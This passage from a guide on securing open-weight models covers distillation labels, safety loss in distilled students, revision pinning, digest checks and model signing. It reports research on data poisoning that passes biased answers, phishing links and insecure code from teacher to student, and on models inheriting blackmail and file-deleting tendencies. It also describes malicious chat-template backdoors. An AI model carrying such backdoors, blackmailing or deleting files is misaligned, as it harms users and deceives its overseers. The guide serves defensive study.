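If the student scores Canberra and Sydney at 3 each and Melbourne at 1, its probabilities at a temperature of 2 are about 42%, 42% and 16%. The sum is 0.12, and multiplying it by T² gives 0.48. At the normal temperature, the student gives the correct word, Canberra, a probability of 0.47, so −ln q is 0.76. With α at 0.5, the loss is 0.62, and training reduces it by raising Canberra's score relative to the other two.

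The other form of distillation needs only the teacher's text. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer sends prompts to the teacher, collects its replies and trains the student to reproduce them. Only the first part of the loss remains, with the teacher's reply as the text to predict, so the student gets no information about the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible words.

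Developers often cannot choose which form of distillation to use. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini because OpenAI does not release that model's probabilities. A hub model named after a closed model such as Claude therefore most likely learned from text, if it learned from that teacher at all.

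### Why people trust the name

Someone who reads "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B" will probably expect a model small enough for a laptop to have much of R1's ability. DeepSeek's larger distilled models partly support that expectation. *DeepDistill* (2025) lists the 32-billion-parameter version at 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and R1 at 79.8%. The gap was a little wider on a programming test, where the distilled model scored 57.2% and R1 scored 65.9%.

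Reputable developers also use distillation. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), citing the model card, reports that DeepSeek trained the 7B model on 800,000 curated examples. The Frontier Model Forum notes in *Adversarial Distillation* that leading developers distil their own flagship models into smaller ones, and Chaudhari and colleagues point to services from Google and OpenAI that let customers distil models too. An unknown publisher who puts "distilled" in a model's name follows a practice people have already seen at companies they trust.

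There is less evidence about how the name affects people's choices. *I see models being a whole other thing* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 108 Hugging Face users, most of whom had also created models. Of the 34 who gave usable explanations of how model names differ from ordinary software package names, 30 said model names carry more information about the contents. Participants most wanted a name to include the architecture (64%), the size (57%) and the task (53%). They were less interested in how the model was made, which is the kind of information "distilled" gives.

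The survey also asked how people notice a wrong name. Of the 52 who answered, 36 read the model card or other files that come with the model, and 24 ran or inspected the model itself. Reading the card can catch a careless mistake, but it is a poor defence against a dishonest publisher, who chooses the name and writes the card.

No one in that survey was asked whether "distilled" would make them trust a model more. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that names combining an identifier with a training method were among the most downloaded of the common naming patterns. But distillation is only one of many training methods, and popular publishers may simply favour such names. That the word earns trust is therefore a plausible inference, and the attackers behind the fake privacy filter seem to have relied on that trust when they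 named one of their repositories.

### What the name leaves open

Publishers choose their models' names, and Hugging Face accepts a famous teacher's name whether or not that teacher was used in training. Some honest publishers leave the teacher out of the name. For example, the card for dustin2050's *FinRAG Trading Expert* credits a model called GLM-5.2, but the repository's name includes only the student, gpt-oss-120b.

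Claims that a model was distilled from a closed model are especially hard to check. Mosaic Theory's *The Distillation Pipeline Is Open for Business* (2026), a blog post and fairly weak source, describes a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model distilled from the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6. A 2-billion-parameter variant followed within a day, and an uncensored 9-billion-parameter one by the weekend. An outsider cannot tell from a name like "Claude-distilled" whether Claude wrote the training text. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies usually hide their models' full reasoning from users, so even a publisher who did use Claude may not have had its full reasoning to train on.

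The teacher's name doesn't imply that its developer approved the distillation, either. The Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under an open model's permissive licence. It calls copying from a closed model without permission adversarial, and warns that the copy may gain the teacher's abilities without the safety measures around them. The Forum has an interest here because it represents companies whose models other people copy, but the dispute is real. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that the White House and all the leading American laboratories have accused Chinese firms of illicit distillation. Those firms include DeepSeek, whose R1 models did much to make the "distilled" label familiar.

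These doubts mostly disappear when the teacher's developer publishes the student from its own account, as DeepSeek did with R1, but they still apply when a stranger reposts or converts the model under the same name. Even a genuine, approved distillation can produce a student that refuses less than its teacher.

### Students often refuse less

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three larger teacher models into smaller student models of the same families. All six had safety training. The researchers used a standard set of about 15,000 harmless instructions and gave equal weight to the teacher and the reference answers. They formatted the training examples with a chat template's special markers in one version of the experiment and left them as plain text in the other. They then sent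 the students harmful requests in the normal chat format.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded. For each student, it uses the test on which chat-format distillation did the most damage. The last column shows, for comparison, the result when the student trained on the same data without a teacher.

| Student and test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | No teacher, chat format |
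|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

For Gemma and Qwen, training without a teacher did as much harm as distillation, so the teacher was probably not the main cause. That fits what Hossain and colleagues found about fine-tuning on harmless data. Llama, however, lost considerably more with a teacher than without one. The format mattered a great deal in all three, and a deployer can't learn the format from a model's name.

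Training a student on a teacher's refusals can make the student less safe. Zhang and colleagues, the team that used o1-mini, collected the teacher's replies to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, all designed to draw out harmful answers, and trained three students on them. On a separate set of 3,150 prompts, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3 8B. Llama 3 8B's rate rose slightly, but that could have been chance. The teacher's own rate was 3.1%.

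The researchers attributed part of the damage to the kind of refusals in the data. An automated judge classed a third of o1-mini's replies as borderline, meaning they discussed a dangerous subject carefully instead of declining. When the team removed those replies, the damage shrank and in some cases reversed, but the student models' scores in school mathematics still fell.

Other results are more mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with instruction-trained ones. In one privacy test, the distilled models leaked private information 49.7% of the time, against 96.5% for the others. But they also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, which the instruction-trained models almost never did.

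A larger or more capable teacher in a distilled model's name does not reliably mean a safer model either. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained students for safety on the reasoning of several teachers and found that the students' safety did not follow the teachers' size or ability.

### Unwanted traits can pass to a student

A student can also pick up faults that an honest publisher never noticed in the teacher. Chaudhari and colleagues imagined an attacker who works as a contractor on the teacher's training data and has no access to the student. The researchers added 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the data, to make the teacher give biased answers on one task. The teacher then gave such answers 69.4% of the time and the student 76.9%. One student ended its summary of a bad product review by recommending an invented shop, Gibble Shopping. Other versions of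 the attack inserted phishing links or insecure code, and the filters the researchers tried did not reliably catch them.

A student model can pick up a trait that its training text never mentions. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a teacher model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The researchers passed on harmful tendencies in the same way. The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, or closely matched ones. Such models store information in similar ways, so training one to match the other on any task can make the rest of its behaviour more similar too. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found that an AI agent trained on records of seemingly safe work acquired its teacher's strong tendency to delete files.

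In July 2026 the company CTGT reported a case where a teacher model's censorship did not pass to its students. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the test in a forum post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach OpenAI's GPT-OSS on finance tasks. It then asked 152 pairs of questions, each matching a politically sensitive topic in China with a comparable one elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, the teacher's scores differed by 45 points between the Chinese and the other questions. Every student stayed within one point of the model it had started from.

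CTGT sells distilled models, so the result suits its business, but it published its questions and code. The larger problem is the test's narrow scope. Readers of the post objected that nobody should expect training on finance to transfer censorship, and one quoted CTGT's write-up as listing only 220 training prompts. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that the study covered only one pairing of models and did not test general safety refusals.

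Arthur Conmy got the opposite result in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*. The teacher was a Qwen model that denied documented facts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government about 44% of the time. A small Llama model with no chat training learned from Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts. Conmy removed the only four answers that a classifier flagged as related to China, but the student still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before distillation. The owl effect probably doesn't explain this, since Llama and Qwen are different model families. Follow-up work suggests that general political content in the data may have been responsible.

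The two experiments are compatible. CTGT gave a finished chat model a small amount of narrow training, while Conmy taught a raw model how to answer almost everything. A raw model has more to learn from its teacher because it hasn't already been trained how to respond. Still, the outcome is hard to predict. In Conmy's other tests, a Gemma teacher blackmailed in nearly every run of a contrived office scenario. A Qwen student picked up none of this behavior, but the rate in an Nvidia model rose from about 5% to 26%.

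In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, a Google DeepMind team tried to find out which training examples carry such traits. The team trained an early version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts, each time with answers from a different source. Whether the trained model resorted to blackmail in the test scenario, or doubted that the year was really 2026, depended mostly on which model had written the answers. Deleting the 540 prompts that involved role-play had almost no effect on blackmail, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with another source's largely removed it. A publisher's promise to have filtered out the bad examples is therefore a weaker assurance than it sounds.

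For the tutoring company, the student model's starting point may matter more than the famous teacher model. If a publisher trained a Qwen chat model on Claude's answers to mathematics problems, most of the refusals the company saw in March were probably left over from the original Qwen model.

### An ordinary reason to replace all the weights

The label also gives a publisher a believable explanation for a later change. A distilled model can always be made a closer imitation, and finding a better teacher, collecting more examples or fixing a training mistake are all normal reasons to retrain the student. Retraining can change almost every number in the weight files. If the September update to the tutoring model came with the note "improved distillation, better reasoning", its users would expect completely new weights, which they would not expect if the note only mentioned a corrected typo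 in the chat template.

Respected laboratories revise models after release. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that DeepSeek updated V4 Flash with further fine-tuning. Many users may not expect such a revision to change a model's name. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, only 40% thought that a changed training method might call for a new kind of model name, and 29% thought so about changed training data. The question concerned names like "distilBERT", so some of the other respondents may still have expected a new version number.

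A publisher could support the note with a higher test score that means little. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), DeepSeek's smallest distilled R1 model scored from 18.3% to 36.7% on AIME 2024 across sixteen random seeds, the numbers that control the randomness in its answers. A publisher could run the old weights several times and present the best score as a large improvement.

If a user then complained that the new version refused fewer requests, the publisher could cite Budathoki and colleagues and call it a known side effect, which might well be true.

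### Questions for the model card

A deployer can check the model card for answers to the following questions, and ask the publisher about any it doesn't cover. Both sources give only the publisher's claims, although a deployer can test some claims about which models it was derived from by examining the weights.

- **Which model did the student start from, and at which revision?** "Qwen" is too vague, because a raw Qwen model and a chat-trained one have very different refusals.
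- **Who was the teacher, and how did the publisher get its answers?** For a closed model, the card should give the exact version and explain why the publisher thinks its terms allow this use.
- **Did the student learn from probabilities or from text?** A claim to have used the probabilities of a closed model that does not release them would be a reason to doubt the rest of the card.
- **What was in the training data?** The number of examples, their subjects and their format all affect what a student picks up. Published data helps, but the owl experiment is a reminder that harmless-looking data can still carry a trait.
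- **What did the publisher do to keep the refusals?** Replacing bad answers with good ones seems to work better than deleting them.
- **How often did the starting model and the student each comply with the same harmful requests?** The teacher's safety score is no substitute for this comparison.
- **What changed since the last version, and why does it have the same name?** "Improved distillation" is too little to go on. The publisher should be able to say what was different about the teacher, the data or the method, and give new refusal results alongside the old ones.

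## Fixing the version that was approved

The answers on a model card and the tutoring company's March tests each apply to one version of a model. The company can pin the version it tested by naming its revision in the code. A malicious update then never reaches its servers, so nobody has to recognise it.

### What a pin prevents

Suppose the company runs its model on 40 servers, each with a 25% chance of restarting on any given day, and a server that restarts loads the newest version. After d days, the expected share of servers running a malicious update is:

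1 − 0.75ᵈ

That is 25% (10 servers) after one day, about 44% (17 or 18) after two, and about 87% (35) after seven. If the company had pinned the March revision, the number would be zero however often the servers restarted.

A quick takedown only partly limits the damage. Hugging Face disabled the Mir2k models a day or two after their templates changed, and by then 10 to 18 of this company's servers would have been affected. If the publisher restored the old files on "main" after two days and the company did nothing, about four servers would still be running the malicious version on day seven because they would not have restarted since loading it.

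Real restarts are less regular than this. A company that releases new code every evening may restart all 40 servers at once, while one that rarely changes its service may go weeks without loading anything.

### The procedure

1. Choose a revision and write down its full commit hash. The newest one is not always the best choice, since a revision that has been public for several weeks has given other people time to find faults in it.
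2. Download the whole repository at that commit to a separate machine. Calculate a digest for every file, using a standard function such as SHA-256, and keep the list where neither the publisher nor the servers can change it. Run the tests on these files.
3. Copy the tested files to storage that the company controls, often called a private mirror, and let very few people write to it.
4. Make every server load the model from the mirror, and block the servers from reaching the hub.
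5. Each time a server loads the model, compare the files with the list. If a file is missing, unexpected or different, the server should refuse to start.

The tutoring company may have run its March tests without recording a revision. If the test machine still has its download cache, the company can recover the hash from the folder's name. Otherwise, it should choose a revision and run the tests again.

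Pinning a version without mirroring it keeps out new weights but leaves the company dependent on the hub. If the publisher deletes the repository, a new server can't download the approved files. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig advises teams to back up model weights as rigorously as databases. In the same article, Jeremy Powell of Sumo Logic recommends controlling outgoing network traffic. This would also have helped against the fake privacy filter, because its script fetched its instructions from another site.

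The last step needs a firm rule for errors, such as a server failing to read the list of digests or the checking program crashing. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, proposes that a server should refuse to start after any such error, as well as after a mismatch. Otherwise an attacker who controls the storage could delete the evidence needed for the check and get the altered model through. The proposal includes a warning-only mode for companies still moving to the new system, but Kliukovkin says this mode should not count as protection.

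Strict checking lets an attacker with access to the storage stop new servers from starting. Kliukovkin accepts that trade-off, and the tutoring company probably should too. Servers already running would carry on, and an afternoon of slow service is better than a tutor that answers a child's question about overdosing.

### Why a commit hash is stronger than a tag

The publisher can delete a tag such as "v1.0" and attach the same name to another commit, even though a tag looks more permanent than a moving branch such as "main". A deployer who requests "v1.0" could therefore receive a different version from the one they approved if the publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's password, moves the tag.

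Git calculates a commit hash from the contents of the commit, so different files produce a different hash. Someone who takes over the account, or registers its name after it has been deleted, can't put new weights under the old hash. If a program requests the old commit from a re-registered account, it will get the original files if the new owner has uploaded the original history, and an error otherwise.

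Bandit, a free program that searches Python code for insecure patterns, applies this distinction automatically through its *B615* check. Since version 1.8.6, released on 3 July 2025 (SourceForge, 2025), it has flagged Hugging Face downloads that specify no revision, or only a branch or tag. It reads only Python, so it will not find a model selected in a desktop app.

The separate list of digests is still worth keeping. A commit hash identifies what the hub should deliver, but the library loads a cached copy without contacting the hub, so tampering with the files on the company's own disk could go unnoticed. Git's 40-character hashes also use SHA-1, an older function for which researchers have created two different files with the same hash. That attack is difficult, and git has defences against it, but SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

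Version numbers in model names are a much poorer guide than any of these. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* examined 52,227 releases and found 148 different naming practices. Of the changes that publishers made to weight files, 40.87% appeared neither in the version part of the name nor in the documentation. Some publishers distinguished major from minor versions, but the researchers found no significant difference in the kinds of change each contained and concluded that publishers often choose the numbers arbitrarily. Hugging Face has no official standard for what a version number such as "v2" means.

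### Pinning everything the model loads

Mir2k changed its models' behavior by editing their chat templates. A deployer who had fixed the weights at the approved version but kept fetching the newest template would still have received the harmful instruction. A changed tokenizer can turn the same question into different numbers before the model processes it, and changed Python code can do anything the server's permissions allow. The version the company tested includes all of these files.

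Specifying a commit hash pins every file in a repository only if the software uses that hash for every file. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* describes a 2026 flaw that made the model server vLLM load some files from the default branch even when the deployer had specified a revision. For the speech model Kimi-Audio, vLLM loaded the main weights from the approved revision but the part that processes sound from the newest one. When a deployer named a single GGUF file directly, vLLM ignored the revision.

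The flaw affected people who had followed the advice in security guides, and their records would have shown the approved commit. Nobody has reported that an attacker used the flaw, and the developers have fixed it. A server that could read only from a private mirror would have failed to reach the hub for the missing files instead of loading new ones without warning, which is a good reason to combine a pin with a network block.

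Siddiq and colleagues also analysed developers' discussions and found that many developers confuse pinning with the setting that permits a model's own code to run. Some believed that choosing a revision also gave that permission, or that giving permission also fixed the revision. The permission determines whether the code runs, and the revision determines which version of it runs, so a deployer who needs custom code has to set both.

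A product may contain several models, plus instructions and filters that its developers adjusted to suit them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that such systems need an equivalent of a lockfile, the file that records the exact version of every library a software project uses. The tutoring company's lockfile could list the model's commit and digests, its standing instruction, any filter, and the version of the program that runs the model. If the company later had to restore the March system, it could bring back the combination it tested instead of combining the old weights with September's instructions.

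### Checking one version and loading another

In 2026 researchers found that Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, could check one version of a repository and then load a different one. Like Transformers, the library was supposed to run a repository's own Python code only with the user's permission. To check for such code, it first requested the configuration file from the hub. If the file didn't call for custom code, the library requested the rest of the repository separately.

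If the user had not specified a commit, each request returned the latest version. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), a publisher who changed the repository between the two requests could pass the check with a harmless version and then deliver one that contained code. The user received a working model and saw no warning.

The gap lasted about half a second in the test that OSV describes, and about 0.3 seconds according to *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026). Nobody could time a change to catch one chosen user, and the attack failed if the user already had all the files. But the publisher of a popular model could switch repeatedly between a clean and a harmful version and catch some of the people downloading it. Naming a commit hash prevented the attack, because both requests then returned the same files.

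Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran reported the problem to Hugging Face in March 2026, and version 0.38.0 of the library fixed it about six weeks later. They also found a similar weakness in Transformers. After a user had allowed custom code, some parts of Transformers looked up the newest commit again before fetching the code. Transformers printed a warning that the file was new but still ran it.

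A private mirror would have prevented only some of these problems. Loading from a local folder avoided the gap between the two requests, but a related flaw made Diffusers skip its permission check for local folders. Someone who had copied a repository without reading its code could therefore have run that code without agreeing to it. Deployers still have to update the library even if the model never changes.

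People can make the same mistake without any flaw in the software. An employee of the tutoring company might test a model through an online demonstration on Monday and copy the commit hash from the repository's page on Thursday. If the publisher uploaded new weights on Wednesday, the company would pin a version that nobody there had tested. This is why the procedure is to download the files first and then test those same files.

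### How long the digest check takes

A large model takes a long time to download, and a deployer may worry that checking every byte will make this worse. Kliukovkin measured the cost in July 2026 as part of work on KServe, a widely used system for running models on groups of servers. The test files had the sizes of models with about one, seven and 70 billion parameters. This table gives the median time for the two larger sizes:

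| Size | Download without a check | Check during download | Check after download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s (+7.0%) |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

Checking during the download added less than 0.1% to the time it took, which is within normal variation. The processor could calculate the digest faster than the data arrived, so it never slowed the transfer. Checking afterwards took about 20 minutes because the test machine, with 32 GB of memory, could not hold the 140 GB file and had to read it all from disk again.

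For a tutoring company with a seven-billion-parameter model, even the slower method would add only 13 seconds. The results come from one machine with a fairly slow disk and a storage service running alongside it. On much faster storage, calculating the digest might slow the download.

Kliukovkin also compared ways of storing the model. KServe normally downloads a model from outside storage each time a server program starts, which took about 41 minutes for the 140 GB file. When the model was in a container image (a package that the machine can keep after the first download), the first download took about twice as long as an ordinary model download, but later starts took under 12 seconds. A company that adds servers during busy hours could save time by keeping approved files close to the machines that use them. Kliukovkin wrote the code for the container method, so the comparison is not neutral,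 but the measurements and the test program are public.

When files are kept locally, another program with access to the folder could alter them after the check but before the model loads. In KServe, the main program can also restart by itself and reuse the files without a new check. Giving the model server read-only access reduces the danger, but does not remove it if something else on the machine can still write to the folder. Kliukovkin's checking system was still a proposal when these results came out, and how it should handle Hugging Face revisions that can change was an open question.

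### How many projects pin their models

*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) searched 200 open-source systems that use language models and found missing version pins in 72 of them, or 36%. That figure is not an estimate for downloaded models, because the paper's definition also covered models accessed through a company's API. For example, a program that requested "gpt-4o" from OpenAI counted as unpinned because OpenAI can change which model that name refers to, whereas "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" counted as pinned.

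The researchers checked 23 of the tool's alerts about missing pins by hand and confirmed 22, but they did not measure how many cases it missed. Their larger study the next year, *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), tested an expanded version of the tool, which found 84 of 98 unpinned uses in a hand-labelled sample and raised 13 false alarms. Many of its errors came from settings outside the file it was examining.

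Studies limited to model hubs found that pinning was much rarer. Only 47 of the 401 projects Yasmin and colleagues studied, or 12%, specified a version of any model from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub, a smaller site. They counted tags as versions, so even fewer may have used a commit hash. Their copies of the projects date from February 2024, and pinning may have become more common since.

*Silent Injection*, by Hinds and Kammel, used a stricter standard. Hinds and Kammel examined 1,668 GitHub repositories that used Hugging Face's libraries and classed 1,618 as unsafe, 48 as partly safe and two as safe. They counted branches and tags as unsafe. They also included downloads of datasets and single files, so a project could be classed as unsafe because of something other than its model's weights. Hinds also wrote the Bandit check and has an interest in drawing attention to the problem. Still,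 both hub studies found, using different methods, that most projects do not pin versions.

All of these figures come from public code. A company may pin its models in private settings that researchers can't see, or load them from a mirror that makes the revision in the code irrelevant. A public project may also be an experiment that nobody relies on. The studies give a good idea of what developers do by default, but not of how many products for children would load a malicious update.

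### What a pin costs, and what it cannot fix

Staying on the approved version blocks good updates as well as bad ones. The publisher may correct a chat template that garbled some conversations, or retrain a model that answered dangerous questions when asked in French. The tutoring company would keep the old fault until someone there noticed the repair and chose to adopt it.

The company could take a long time to move to a newer revision. Developers already put off updating ordinary libraries for fear of breaking something, and Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that they change their models even less often. The company could assign a named employee to read the repository's history every month, and it could rerun its tests before moving to a newer revision.

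*Pinning ML model revisions for compatibility and security*, from the hosting company Baseten, says that pinning a model is not always necessary. It recommends a pin or a private copy for models that run their own code, for evaluations, and where an application's security requirements call for it. This advice seems reasonable for a weekend project, but the tutoring company trusted its model because of a test, and the result means little if the model can change the next day.

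A pin also preserves whatever was wrong with the approved version. The timdedid models appear to have had a backdoor in their templates from the day they went online. If a company had pinned one of them, copied it to a private mirror and checked every digest, each check would have passed and the backdoor would still have been there.

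## Checking signatures, and what they prove

The tutoring company can use a pin to check that its servers are running the files it tested, but not to check who made them. It can use a signature for that, as long as it knows whose signature to expect. Knowing who made the files matters when the company first downloads a model, gets a copy from a mirror or considers a newer revision.

### How a publisher signs a model

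Signing uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from some data. Anyone who has the matching public key can use it to check that the signature fits the data, but not to make a new signature.

Software companies have long signed their programs this way. For models, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has defined a format called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works as follows:

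1. The publisher's signing program computes a digest for every file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. The program writes the file names and digests into a single list, called a manifest, with a fixed layout so that the same files always produce the same list.
3. The program signs the manifest with the private key.
4. The publisher uploads the manifest and signature together as one small file beside the model. The model's own files stay as they were.
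5. The deployer's program checks that the signature comes from the expected signer. It then recomputes the digests of the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest.

Suppose an attacker edits the chat template on a mirror. The template's digest no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker updates the manifest to match, the publisher's signature is no longer valid for it. The attacker can then sign the new manifest with their own key, which produces a valid signature. A deployer who checks only that the signature is valid, and not who made it, would accept the attacker's version.

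*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains why the format has one signature for the whole manifest. If each file had its own signature, deployers would have to collect and check many signatures, and the files could get out of sync. An attacker could also combine the weights from one signed release with the template from another, and every file would still pass its signature check.

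CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. If the publisher signs only at upload, the signature will cover any such changes. Google (2025) mapped the points at which someone could tamper with a model during production and concluded that signing could prevent tampering at most of them.

### Sigstore's ten-minute certificates

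A publisher with a private key has to protect it for years, and anyone who copies it can sign whatever they like. Sigstore, a free signing service that OpenSSF supports, lets publishers log in to an account instead. Sigstore describes the process:

1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys.
2. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues a token confirming the publisher's email address. If an automated process does the signing, the token identifies that process.
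3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the identity.
4. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. The program records the digest, signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log.

The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. A deployer who trusts the log's clock can still check the signature a year later, because the log's timestamp shows that the publisher signed within those ten minutes. Sigstore's *Security model* says that Rekor's operator could fake a timestamp more easily over a short period than a long one, so Rekor signs its timestamps and keeps them as evidence.

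The deployer has to specify both the signer's identity and the identity provider. IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, tells users of Granite models to expect a particular IBM email address, confirmed by IBM's login service. If a deployer accepted any provider, a careless provider could confirm that address for an impostor.

Fulcio accepts a valid login as proof of identity, so someone who takes over the publisher's login can obtain a genuine certificate. Sigstore's *Threat Model* therefore advises signers to use two-factor login and to monitor the log for uses of their identity.

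Rekor is a transparency log that anyone can read. Its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. If a thief signs a model in the publisher's name, the publisher can find the entry afterwards, but someone has to check the log. The security company Trail of Bits warns in *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) that being in the log does not make an entry trustworthy. A program called rekor-monitor alerts people when someone uses their identity, but in December 2025 the company was still preparing it for everyday use.

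### Which attacks a signature stops

An attacker can get control of a model's files in several ways, and a signature helps against some of them much more than others.

| What happens | Does checking the signature catch it? |
|---|---|
| Someone alters files on the hub, a mirror or a cache | Yes, if the deployer learned the expected signer from another source |
| A stranger registers a deleted account's name | Yes, unless the stranger also gets the old signing identity |
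| A thief takes over the publisher's hub account | Only if the publisher signs with a separate login or key |
| The publisher sells the account | Only if the publisher keeps the signing identity |
| A converter alters a quantised copy | No, because the original signature doesn't cover converted files |
| The publisher signs a malicious update | No |

Signing gives the most protection when somebody changes the files after the publisher has signed them. An intruder who controlled a hub could display false digests, badges and download counts, but could not produce the publisher's signature. But the deployer needs an independent way to find out who should have signed. In NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, users download the company's certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the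 certificate together. A deployer who had saved NVIDIA's certificate months earlier would notice the change.

A signature would also have protected the users of DentalAI, the imaginary firm whose account name a stranger registers after the account is deleted. The stranger can upload files under the old name but cannot sign them as DentalAI. This protection might fail if the firm also lets its internet domain lapse, because someone could buy the domain, recreate the old email address and perhaps use it to log in to the identity provider.

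A stolen hub account is harder to deal with, because some systems use the hub account as the signing identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, in which the hub automatically signs every upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity. Publishers don't have to do anything extra, which should encourage them to take part, and users can detect any later change to the files. But the hub will also sign a poisoned model if a thief uploads it from the publisher's account.

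Hugging Face's "Verified" badge has a similar weakness. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that a publisher can sign commits with GPG, an older signing program, and upload the public key to their Hugging Face account. The hub then marks those commits as verified. A thief with full control of the account could probably add a new key and get the badge for their own commits, but one who had stolen only an access token for uploading files might not be able to. IBM's arrangement is stronger, since anyone who stole its Hugging Face password would still have to get past IBM's own login.

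When signing is automated, security depends on who can start the process. PyPI's *Security model*, which covers signed packages on the main public index of Python software, warns that signing does not replace limits on who can trigger a release.

If the publisher is the attacker, the signature is still genuine. Kliukovkin writes that a signature proves "provenance, not intent". If Mir2k had signed its two models at upload and again after replacing the templates, a deployer's check would have passed both times. A signature could even help a malicious publisher if users took a "signed" label as evidence that somebody had examined the model.

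### Genuine signatures on the wrong files

An honest publisher's signature can also mislead a deployer. Kliukovkin points out that if a deployer accepts anything from a trusted signer, every model that signer has ever signed will pass the check.

Suppose the tutoring model's publisher signed and released a version in March that answered dangerous questions when asked in French, and fixed it in June. The publisher also signs a raw model that has had no safety training, for use by researchers. An attacker who controls a mirror can't forge the publisher's signature, but can choose which of these signed models to deliver.

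The Update Framework, or TUF, is a design for secure software updates that dates from 2009. The Update Framework's *Security* defines three attacks that apply here:

- In a **rollback attack**, the attacker supplies files older than those the user has already seen. The tutoring company has the June version, and the mirror sends it the March version as if it were an update.
- In an **indefinite freeze attack**, the attacker keeps supplying files the user already has. The company has the March version and never learns that the June repair exists.
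- In **wrong software installation**, the attacker supplies a trusted file that is not the one the user wanted. The company asks for the chat model and gets the raw one.

The signature is genuine in all three cases. To catch the substitution, the company's program has to check that the signed information gives the right model name and a version at least as new as the last one it accepted. It also needs a way to tell whether a newer version exists.

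A pin blocks the rollback and the wrong model, because their digests differ from the approved ones. It can't reveal a freeze, since a pinned server is supposed to keep loading the same files. The company also has no approved digests for an untested revision, so it relies on the name and version when it fetches one for testing.

Under TUF, several groups of keys each sign a different kind of statement. The Update Framework calls these groups roles:

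- The root role states which keys the other roles may use. Its own keys should stay offline.
- The targets role signs the list of files with their sizes and digests.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current version of every such list, which prevents an attacker from combining lists from different dates.
- The timestamp role is an automatic process that regularly signs a short statement identifying the latest snapshot.

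If each timestamp expires after a day, an attacker who replays Monday's statement on Thursday will fail, because the user's program will detect that it is out of date. The attacker can still block the update, but the lack of a current timestamp will show that the program may be missing something. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular statements "heartbeats" and describes them as TUF's most controversial part, because they address quite a narrow threat. They also require the publisher to keep a signing service running, which is a lot of work for a volunteer who has released one model.

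Model signing does not yet do all of this. Maruseac and colleagues described an OMS file's section for extra information as optional and said support for it was still to come, so a deployer cannot assume that every signed model states its version. Kliukovkin's proposed checks for KServe, the model-serving system, would compare the signed model name, and the version if there is one, with the expected values. The proposal leaves open how to prove that a model is current.

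### What could restrain a dishonest publisher

A publisher who acts alone can sign anything. One remedy is to require approval from several people. TUF lets a role have several keys and set a threshold, such as two signatures out of three. If a thief has probability p of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the probability of getting at least two of the three is:

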